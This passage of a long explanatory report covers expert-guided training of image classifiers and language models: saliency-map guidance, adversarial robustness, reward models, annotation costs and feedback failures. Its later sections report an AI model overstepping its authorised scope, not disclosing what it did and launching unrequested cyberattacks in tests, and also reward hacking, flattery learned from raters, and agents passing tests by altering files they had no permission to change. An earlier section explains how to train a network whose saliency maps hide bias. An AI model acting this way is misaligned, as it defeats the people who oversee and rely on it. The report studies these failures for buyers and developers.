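| Guesmi and colleagues' combination | 55.7% |

In this comparison, adversarial training did worse than no defence and worse than guessing randomly among the ten digits. It used examples from a single-step attack, and the comparison didn't include training on PGD examples, a stronger and more common defence. The combination's lead over adversarial training is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a good defence. Even the best network misclassified more than 40% of the digits.

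All three attacks also follow the network's gradients, which the training method changes. A network can resist such attacks merely because its gradients have become uninformative, and an attack that doesn't use gradients may still succeed. *Top-GAP* (2024), which describes a method that limits the area a network uses and needs no human marks, includes a check for this. Its networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10, including under the Square attack, which uses no gradient information. Guesmi and colleagues report no equivalent check. They also describe their result as contrary to the findings of Karkehabadi's group, which studied the same question in *Does Saliency-Based Training Bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?* (Karkehabadi, 2023).

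The closest test of human guidance is *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which attacked networks trained with the "neural harmonizer", a routine that encourages a network to use the same features as people. The attacks still worked, but they were detectable and affected the parts of an object that people use to recognise it. This helps if a person checks the image before anyone acts on the prediction, but an automated system without that check would still make the mistake.

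Existing annotations may also help defend classifiers against adversarial attacks. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes using saliency maps to imitate adversarial training, or bounding boxes or segmentation masks instead if a dataset already has them. The method improved robustness more when the maps were finer.

This evidence doesn't show whether marks like CYBORG's protect a classifier from attack. When Boyd and colleagues claim that CYBORG reduces "fragility", they mean that it generalises better to new types of data. Piland and colleagues leave adversarial robustness to future work. A buyer who expects attacks should treat protection against them as a separate requirement and budget for adversarial training. That training is slow, and Li and colleagues note that it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat.

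### Overconfidence

A guided classifier might also give a probability of 0.99 to answers that are right only 80% of the time. Direct evidence is lacking because Piland and colleagues leave uncertainty estimation to future work too. Published AUC figures can't show whether this happens, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks examples.

In the pneumonia example, tripling every score raises the probability of 0.88 to 0.998 and lowers 0.12 to 0.002. The ranking and the AUC stay the same. The CAM also stays the same after scaling, so the change doesn't increase the guidance loss, and it reduces the label loss whenever the training answers are right. Guidance may still reduce overconfidence in methods where it acts as a regulariser, so the direction of its effect is uncertain.

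### Training a model to show a misleading map

In passive fooling, a developer trains a model to show an uninformative map while keeping its accuracy. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, demonstrated this on three networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They continued the training with the usual label loss and an additional penalty:

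λ · average of (model map − chosen mask)²

In one version, the mask marked an arbitrary region, such as the edge of the image. The penalty has the same form as a guidance loss but uses a false mask instead of the expert's map, so anyone who can train a guided classifier can also train a misleading one.

The researchers used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based variant of CAM, and counted a map as fooled when it was close enough to the mask. They then checked the same networks with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network.

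| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Grad-CAM maps fooled | LRP maps fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% | 5.8% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 0.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% | 0.4% |

The maps were misleading even on validation images that the developer had not used, and accuracy fell by less than two points. The last column suggests that a second saliency method can reveal the manipulation, though this isn't guaranteed. When the researchers fooled LRP instead, they also fooled Grad-CAM in 42% of cases on ResNet50 and 36% on DenseNet121.

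In another version, the penalty reduced the map's values at the pixels that had originally mattered most, but the network still used the old evidence. Heo, Joo and Moon tested this by disturbing parts of each image in order of importance and measuring how quickly the predictions deteriorated. When they followed the original map, the fooled network's predictions deteriorated almost exactly as the original network's had. When they followed the fooled network's map, its predictions deteriorated more slowly than with a random order, so the new map pointed to parts that mattered less than random ones.

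They also trained a network to predict income from personal data, and its LRP explanation gave high importance to race and sex. After they altered the network to fool LRP, the explanation gave no importance to either, while accuracy was essentially unchanged. A regulator who relied on the explanation would have approved a biased model.

Piland and colleagues repeated the demonstration on tasks used in guided training. They trained one DenseNet each for X-rays, irises and faces with the ordinary guidance loss, but replaced the human maps with a false one that marked the image edges. Most of the example maps they show highlight the edges, although one iris map was only slightly distorted. They give no figures for how often the fooling worked.

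### Looking at both classes

A two-class network is easy to fool partly because its decision depends on the difference between two scores, while the usual map shows only one of them. Suppose the pneumonia map is (3, 0, 0, 0) and the healthy map is (0, 0, 0, 0). The scores are 3 and 0, and the probability of pneumonia is 0.95. If the network adds 9 to the last cell of both maps, the scores become 12 and 9, and the probability is still 0.95. But the brightest cell of the pneumonia map, which is now (3, 0, 0, 9), has no effect on the decision.

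Subtracting one map from the other removes the added value and gives (3, 0, 0, 0) again. This is the idea behind Difference Salience. On the fooled networks, Piland and colleagues' difference maps highlighted the chest instead of the edges on a normal X-ray, and the area around the eyes instead of the chin and hair on a face.

On an abnormal X-ray, the difference map highlighted a round medical device and its wires. In that dataset, the abnormal class includes patients with support devices, so the device is legitimate evidence. The map would look the same for a classifier meant to detect disease, but there the device would be a shortcut, because ill patients are more likely to have one.

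Guiding both maps adds little computing time, since both come from the same forward pass. But it slightly lowered AUC on the X-rays, and Piland and colleagues have developed it only for two classes. They also did not test whether a developer who knows about the method could defeat it by putting a false mask into the Difference Salience loss itself. The network might then learn to carry the real evidence into cells at the edge.

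Adversarial training doesn't prevent fooling either. Heo, Joo and Moon fooled an adversarially trained ResNet50, and the network kept its resistance to attacks. Averaging the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image worked better as a defence, since fooling those maps lowered accuracy by about 10 points, counting a prediction as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

### Whether saliency maps are reliable without any tampering

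The doubts about saliency maps that Coglianese and Crum mention come partly from two sets of checks. In the first, Kindermans and colleagues added the same constant to every input value. A network can cancel this shift by adjusting the constants in its first layer, so that it computes the same thing as before. Several saliency methods still produced very different maps. A CAM should pass this check, because the feature maps it uses don't change.

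To test whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned, Adebayo and colleagues replaced its learned weights with random ones, or trained it on random labels, and checked whether the maps changed. Some popular methods gave much the same maps as before, which suggests that their maps depend little on what the network has learned. Grad-CAM passed the test, but Heo, Joo and Moon still fooled it, so passing doesn't make a method trustworthy.

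Boyd and colleagues point out that the maps of CYBORG models are closer to human maps and more consistent between training runs than those of conventional models. The guidance loss would produce both effects even if the underlying evidence had not improved. A set of models fooled with the same mask would also have consistent maps.

Adversarial training may make the maps more useful, though even a clearer map shows only a location. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that the gradient maps of robust networks show more of the image's structure. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), penalizing the difference between the maps of an original and an attacked image made the maps more stable, with little effect on accuracy. *Top-GAP*, however, disputes that adversarial training makes networks more interpretable.

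### Tests before use

A buyer can test for each of these failures directly, using the finished model.

| Possible failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut inside the mark | Add a suspected artefact to the marked area of some images and remove it from others | Predictions change although the real evidence hasn't |
| Distribution shift | Report AUC and missed cases for each hospital or generator, including some that played no part in training or tuning | One source is much worse than the average |
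| Adversarial examples | Run PGD and an attack that uses no gradients, on the whole image and on the background alone | Either attack succeeds too often for the intended use, or the background alone is enough to change predictions |
| Overconfidence | Group predictions by their stated probability and compare it with the share that are correct | Predictions at 0.95 are right much less than 95% of the time |
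| Misleading map | Blur the highlighted areas first, then repeat with areas in random order | Blurring the highlighted areas does no more damage than blurring random ones |

Of these tests, only the artefact test directly addresses the difference between where a classifier looks and which feature it uses there. Someone has to suspect the artefact first, so it makes sense to ask the staff who run the scanners what differs between machines. If adding the streak changes none of 300 predictions, the true rate at which it changes predictions is probably below 1%.

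The test for distribution shift needs enough positive cases from each source. With 100 cancers, a miss rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the test can detect a rise to 30%, as in the skin lesion study, but not a rise to 23%.

Some of these tests need only the model's predictions and maps, but PGD and the difference map require access to its weights. Anyone commissioning a guided classifier should ask for that access in the contract and have someone other than the developer run the tests.

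## Expert guidance of language models: cost, quantity and remaining failures

An image classifier chooses between a few classes, so an expert can guide it by marking the evidence for the right one. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text, and most requests have many acceptable answers. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. Experts usually contribute later, when developers train the model to give answers that people consider good.

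### What experts supply

Suppose a user asks what dose of a medicine to give a 20-kilogram child. A paediatrician could guide the model in four ways.

| Form | What the paediatrician does | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes a good answer | A text to imitate |
| Comparison | Reads two answers and picks the better one | A choice, without the reason for it |
| Step marks | Marks each line of the calculation as right or wrong | The place where the reasoning fails |
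| Rubric | Lists what a good answer must contain, with points for each item | A way to score any answer to this question |

Marks on the individual steps of an answer are the closest equivalent to marks on an image, because they show which part is wrong. A comparison between two answers gives much less detail. If one answer has the right dose and the other is politer, the paediatrician's choice doesn't show which difference decided it.

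Large projects often collect several of these at once. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes a project run by Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. Hundreds of contractors wrote questions users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes similar work by social workers, who write tasks about fictional families, with interview notes, school records and a medical report. A separate team reviews the model's answers.

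### How comparisons train a language model

A language model can learn from demonstrations through ordinary next-word prediction. To use comparisons, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, which reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward A − reward B)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that an expert prefers A is 0.73. The training loss is the cross-entropy for the expert's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the expert chose A and 1.31 if the expert chose B, so each surprising choice pushes the two rewards closer together or reverses their order.

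Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because only the difference matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measurement, and notes that the comparisons do not fully determine its values for answers unlike the ones people compared.

The choice of pairs matters for the same reason. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), how well a reward model learns from a limited sample depends on how clear the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the answers. If experts compare short answers only with other short ones and long answers only with long ones, they may rank each group perfectly, but the data won't show whether a good short answer is better than a mediocre long one. The language model can produce answers of either length, so its training will depend on how the reward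 model happens to score short answers against long ones.

Once the reward model is ready, the developer uses reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The process repeats over many requests. Its usual goal is to maximise

average reward − β · divergence

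The divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model by averaging log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the trained model writes. A larger β keeps the two models closer together. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale of quality. If half the experts strongly prefer a cautious answer and half strongly prefer a direct one, the two answers get equal rewards, which matches neither group's opinion. Averaging maps of image marks has the same problem.

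### What expert time costs

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) quoted an earlier estimate that a human-annotated example for a language model cost $0.50 to $1.00, excluding indirect costs such as designing the task. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because developers increasingly pay for specialists.

Bloomberg found recruiters offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives a top rate of $250 for dermatologists. These rates are at the upper end of what companies advertise. Mercor says it pays an average of about $105 an hour, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, which relays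 New York Times reporting. The industry average for an AI trainer is $31, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, which cites Mercor's summary of salary websites.

Rates can depend as much on the platform as on the profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance that is open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The two platforms probably want different specialists within those fields, so their rates may not be for comparable work. All these rates are what the worker receives, and the platform's own charge is added on top.

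Time per item varies even more than pay. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how language models advise people on Chinese civil law, two lawyers with master's degrees were paid $15 an hour and each spent 15 hours checking 800 short consultations, or about a minute per consultation. The professional translators in *Beyond Prompts* (2026) took a median of 14 minutes to assess one translated segment, while less selectively recruited assessors took 5. For *RAVEL* (2026), writing experts received $10 for scoring nine texts. At Mercor, writing a question, an ideal answer and a rubric took several hours, counted as three in the table.

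| Task | Time | Pay per hour | Cost for one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a legal consultation | 1.1 minutes | $15 | $0.28 |
| Score one text | Paid by the task | | $1.11 |
| Assess a translated segment | 14 minutes | $31 (assumed) | $7.23 |
| Write a question, answer and rubric | 3 hours (assumed) | $45 | $135 |
| The same, by a dermatologist | 3 hours (assumed) | $250 | $750 |

At $135 each, 1,000 demonstrations with rubrics would cost $135,000 before review. At the 2022 estimate, 1,000 examples would have cost $500 to $1,000. The cost has risen because the newer examples require work that takes longer and people who are harder to find. Some examples are still cheap. Undergraduates wrote the 800 consultations for *LexPilot* at $7 an hour, or 70 cents per consultation, and checking by both lawyers brought the total to $1.26 each.

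The industry now buys a great deal of this work. Mercor's network of about 30,000 contractors together earns over $4 million a day, which is about 38,000 hours of work at $105 an hour. One of the social workers El Cronista interviewed is on a team of 40 and estimates that the whole project involves hundreds of people or more.

The general cost formula still applies, but the fixed cost F and the usable fraction y need particular attention. F has to cover selecting the experts. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks for testing language models, required candidates to pass an exam in their field and then a trial annotation. The fraction y can be low because companies often want questions that the current model gets wrong, and these are becoming harder to write. Dagens PS describes a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems that he expects no model to solve for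 two years, and then gets the answer from ChatGPT in half an hour. If the model fails only one problem in five, each usable problem costs five times as much as writing a single problem.

Buyers should also check that experts do the work themselves. Mint reports that Mercor told the Wall Street Journal it had caught some contractors using AI to criticise the model's answers.

### How much experts disagree

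Agreement between experts depends heavily on what they have to decide. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently chose the better research report in each of 5,651 pairs. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), two annotators with PhD-level training decided whether a report satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each item on a fixed list.

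| Decision | Number of items | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two reports is better | 5,651 pairs | 0.43 |
| What score a text deserves | Not stated | 0.71 |
| Whether a report meets a set criterion | 3,695 report–criterion pairs | 0.84 |

The middle row comes from *RAVEL*. The three projects used different material and different people, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the form of the question. Still, a narrower question probably leaves less room for personal taste. In the report comparisons, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

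Experts can agree on whether an answer meets a criterion even when the criterion is a poor one. Two paediatricians may agree that an answer mentions the child's weight but disagree about whether that deserves two points or ten. A buyer of rubrics should therefore have two experts independently write them for the same few questions, then compare their lists of criteria as well as the scores.

In the report comparisons, any two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, and the researchers treat this as a practical upper limit for a model trained on the choices. But a model can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. If every pair split the experts 83 to 17, two experts would agree about 72% of the time, while a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match any one expert 83% of the time. The argument that human judgment limits the model is stronger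 when the majority itself is wrong.

*Thomson* (2026) recommends a procedure for raising agreement among experts without simply buying more hours. The experts first annotate independently, then discuss their differences, and after the full round return only to the items that need it. Discussing the items first can lead experts to agree on wrong answers, and it hides the disagreement that the buyer wanted to measure.

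### Why the published counts are not comparable

Published datasets differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a language model on 1,000 demonstrations. PRM800K, which OpenAI released the same year, has about 800,000 labels on steps in solutions to mathematics problems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a final training set of 26 million comparisons.

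These numbers are for different kinds of data. A demonstration can be several hundred words long, and the model learns to imitate every word. A comparison is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit of information. The labels in PRM800K are also heavily clustered, since they belong to about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. If an expert labels ten steps of one solution, the model still sees only one attempt at one problem.

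Demonstrations and reward models also serve different goals. A thousand demonstrations may be enough to teach a model that already knows a great deal to answer in a helpful format, but they can't teach it a speciality missing from its earlier training. A reward model has the harder job of scoring almost any answer the language model might produce, including bad ones no expert would write.

Most of the comparisons that Liu and colleagues used also involved no new human judgement. They began with 40 million public pairs from more than 40 sources. In the first stage, people carefully checked a small set of pairs, and language models used these as examples when labelling more. After each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for pairs their reward model got wrong and added similar ones. This stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, software alone filtered and relabelled the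 rest.

Data quality mattered more than quantity in this project. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. With curation, an 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for the group's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. The two reward models were built on different language models, so curation may not explain the whole difference.

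Curation helps partly because existing data contains errors. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined public preference datasets and found a non-negligible number of pairs in which a reward model preferred the answer that the label rejects. Either the model or the label could be wrong, but a buyer can have an expert check these pairs first. In simulations, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that reward models trained on noisier comparisons made worse choices.

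### What theory says about adding comparisons

The error in a reward falls steadily as comparisons accumulate. If n experts compare the same two answers and the true probability of preferring A is P, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about

1 / √(n · P · (1 − P))

With P = 0.73, this error is 0.23 for 100 comparisons and 0.11 for 400. Four times as much data halves the error, as in most of statistics. However, developers care more about improving the language model than about measuring rewards precisely, and the model improves far more slowly as data is added.

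Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement:

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

The gain is the rise in average true reward over the starting model, and s is the standard deviation of true rewards among possible answers. M is the number of comparisons, and K is the largest divergence from the starting model that the developer allows. The letter q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request, so it reflects how much comparisons for one request help with another. The table shows the limit in standard deviations when K is too large to matter.

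| Comparisons | q = 1 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 3.9 |

When every comparison is relevant to every request, a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%, because the model improves by finding unusually good answers, and answers become much rarer with each step up in quality. The early comparisons help little if they carry over poorly between requests, and buying more can then bring a larger gain.

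The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. For example, if a developer has the model write 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, K is at most about 1.8, so the gain can't exceed 1.9 standard deviations, however many comparisons trained the reward model. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log(qM). Allowing less divergence than this wastes some of the data, and allowing more risks training the model on the reward model's mistakes.

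They tested the pattern with 1,000 requests and up to 300,000 comparisons, training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gain and fitted better than a straight line or a square-root curve.

But a much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, supplied the comparisons in place of people and also served as the standard of quality in the evaluation, so any bias it had would have counted as correct. The experiments included random noise in the labels, but not a bias shared by all the experts. The theorem also assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs, so it doesn't cover searching for the reward model's errors, as Liu and colleagues did. The formula gives an actual project good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it is a poor way to calculate N.

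### Failures that the feedback causes

Selecting answers for high scores also selects for the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000, perhaps because the answer contains impressive but invented references. If the language model writes one answer, the chance of getting such an answer is 0.1%. If it writes 16 and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance is 1.6%. If it writes 1,000, the chance is 63%. The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases, and would do very well in a test on randomly chosen answers.

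Reinforcement learning has the same effect without generating all the answers at once, because it makes answers that scored well more likely next time. Aouad and colleagues describe experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) that gradually increased this pressure. The true reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then levelled off and fell because the language model increasingly exploited errors.

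Benchmarks for reward models may not give enough warning. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the score on RewardBench, the most widely used test, from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on seven newer tests. A buyer should have experts judge samples of the language model's answers throughout training. If the reward model's scores keep rising while the experts' scores fall, training has gone on too long.

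Flattery can be a faithful copy of what people preferred, with no error by the reward model. Suppose a user makes a mistake and the rater has to choose between an answer that corrects it and one that agrees with the user. Raters who notice the mistake always choose the correction. Those who don't notice choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time. The share who choose the correction is then

x + 0.4 · (1 − x)

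where x is the share who notice. If 10% notice, only 46% choose the correction, and the reward model learns that agreeing is slightly better. If 30% notice, 58% choose the correction and it learns the opposite. The balance tips at one in six. More comparisons from the same raters would only make the reward model more certain of the wrong preference. Experts are worth their price here because they notice more mistakes, at least in their own field.

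In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model flatter users. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users, which weakened the influence of the signals that had held flattery in check. The feedback caused this failure, and OpenAI could reverse it by restoring the earlier version.

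### Failures that the feedback did not remove

Even good expert feedback can lose its effect when a model is trained further. Suppose experts have taught a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a company then trains it on its own customer-service records. The new loss measures only how well the model reproduces those records, so the training may change the weights that produce the refusals. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could make chat models more willing to answer harmful requests. A buyer who adapts an existing model should repeat its safety tests afterwards, because the developer tested a model with different weights.

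The most prominent recent failure concerns what models do when they act on a user's behalf, for example by running programs or using online services. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond the task the user had authorised without asking, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

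According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of keeping a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

Feedback could create this trade-off. Suppose a finished task earns a reward of 1. A model that stays within its scope finishes 60% of tasks, and one that oversteps finishes 90%. If graders notice the overstepping one time in five and deduct c when they do, overstepping earns an average of 0.9 − 0.2c, compared with 0.6 for staying within scope. Overstepping earns a higher average reward unless c is at least 1.5, so a penalty equal to the whole reward for the task would be too small. Graders who read only the final report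 will notice overstepping even less often, and may reward a report that leaves out the unauthorised steps.

OpenAI has not confirmed this possible explanation and plans to investigate what caused the regression. The training may have rewarded completion too heavily, or the experts' feedback may have been sound but included too few situations where the right action was to stop and ask. The case shows that a leading developer's methods had not removed the problem, but not that expert feedback caused it.

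Outside tests found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often it completed an unrequested attack on software suppliers. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports rates of 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Some attacks continued after the instructions had stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

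The institute cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model's awareness of being in a simulation might have affected its behaviour. The rates also count only completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. If Astra and Sol each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in only a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them, the rates would be much the same as those reported. In that case the feedback would have been equally ineffective for both models, and the newer model's greater skill would have made the failure more visible. Developers need to count attempts as well as successes to tell whether the models differ in willingness or in skill.

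### Feedback written by AI

The most obvious way to reduce the need for experts is to have a language model give the feedback. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared the costs for a simple task, identifying which features of a product or service a review praises or criticises. Three crowd workers together cost about £0.41 per example. A model running on the researchers' own machines would cost at most a quarter of a US cent, and one of the most expensive commercial models about 36 cents. Replacing the crowd workers with that commercial model would save very little, but replacing an expert who charges $135 per example would save almost the entire fee, provided that the model's work is good enough.

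Starting from only 15 human-written examples, Honovich and colleagues had a language model write 64,000 instructions with answers, at about two cents each. They trained another model on these and compared it with the same model trained on 64,000 examples from a collection that people had assembled. The model trained on machine-written examples scored lower on that collection's own test (51.9 against 54.0) but higher on LMentry, a test of basic language skills (42.0 against 34.6). It achieved these scores even though the researchers found that only 113 of the 200 machine-written examples they checked were fully correct.

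However, the model that wrote the examples was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. When the original GPT-3 wrote the answers instead, the score of a model trained on 2,000 examples fell from 44.2 to 4.1. Much of that drop occurred because GPT-3 often started with the right answer and then failed to stop. Even so, the method depended on the human work behind the instruction-following model as well as the new human work in the 15 examples, and it would not necessarily reproduce expertise that the model lacked.

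*Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests a middle way, in which people check a small set and AI extends their judgements. In Liu and colleagues' tests, both human annotation and human guidance of the AI labels contributed to the results. Annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The method greatly reduces the number of human judgements needed, but an error in the checked set can spread to millions of pairs, just as a teacher image model's errors spread to its student models.

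### Rubrics and automatic checks

With a rubric, the buyer pays an expert once per question instead of once per answer, because a language model can use the rubric to grade as many answers as training produces. In *DRBench Pro*, grading a report this way with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 27 cents on average. If an expert's rubric costs $135 and the model grades 1,000 answers with it, the total is about 41 cents per answer. An expert who spent 14 minutes grading each answer at $31 an hour would cost $7.23 per answer.

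This saving applies only to questions that have a rubric, and each new question needs its own. A rubric can't penalise a fault that the expert did not foresee, so training on the score may favour answers that meet every listed item but are bad in some other way.

Researchers have therefore tried to generate rubrics automatically. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* trained a model to write a rubric for each research question, using the experts' choices between pairs of reports. On new pairs, the report that the experts preferred scored higher under the generated rubrics 65.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and two experts agree 71.4% of the time, so the rubrics closed about three-quarters of the gap between guessing and expert agreement. A buyer would no longer need an expert for each new question of this kind. But the training data required 16,953 expert judgements, and scores under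 the rubrics still disagreed with the experts' preferences in about a third of cases.

Automatic checks work best in the fields where they exist. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. The model can then make thousands of practice attempts without anyone reading them. According to 凤凰网, this is why software engineering advanced while chatbots remained unreliable at much other work. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write standards to use instead.

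Even in programming, somebody has to choose the problems and write the tests. Tests also check only the result. If an agent's code passes because the agent changed a file it had no permission to touch, it earns the same reward as honest work unless the developer also checks which files changed. For now, as automatic checks improve, more of the remaining expert work consists of deciding what to check, which is harder to price by the item.
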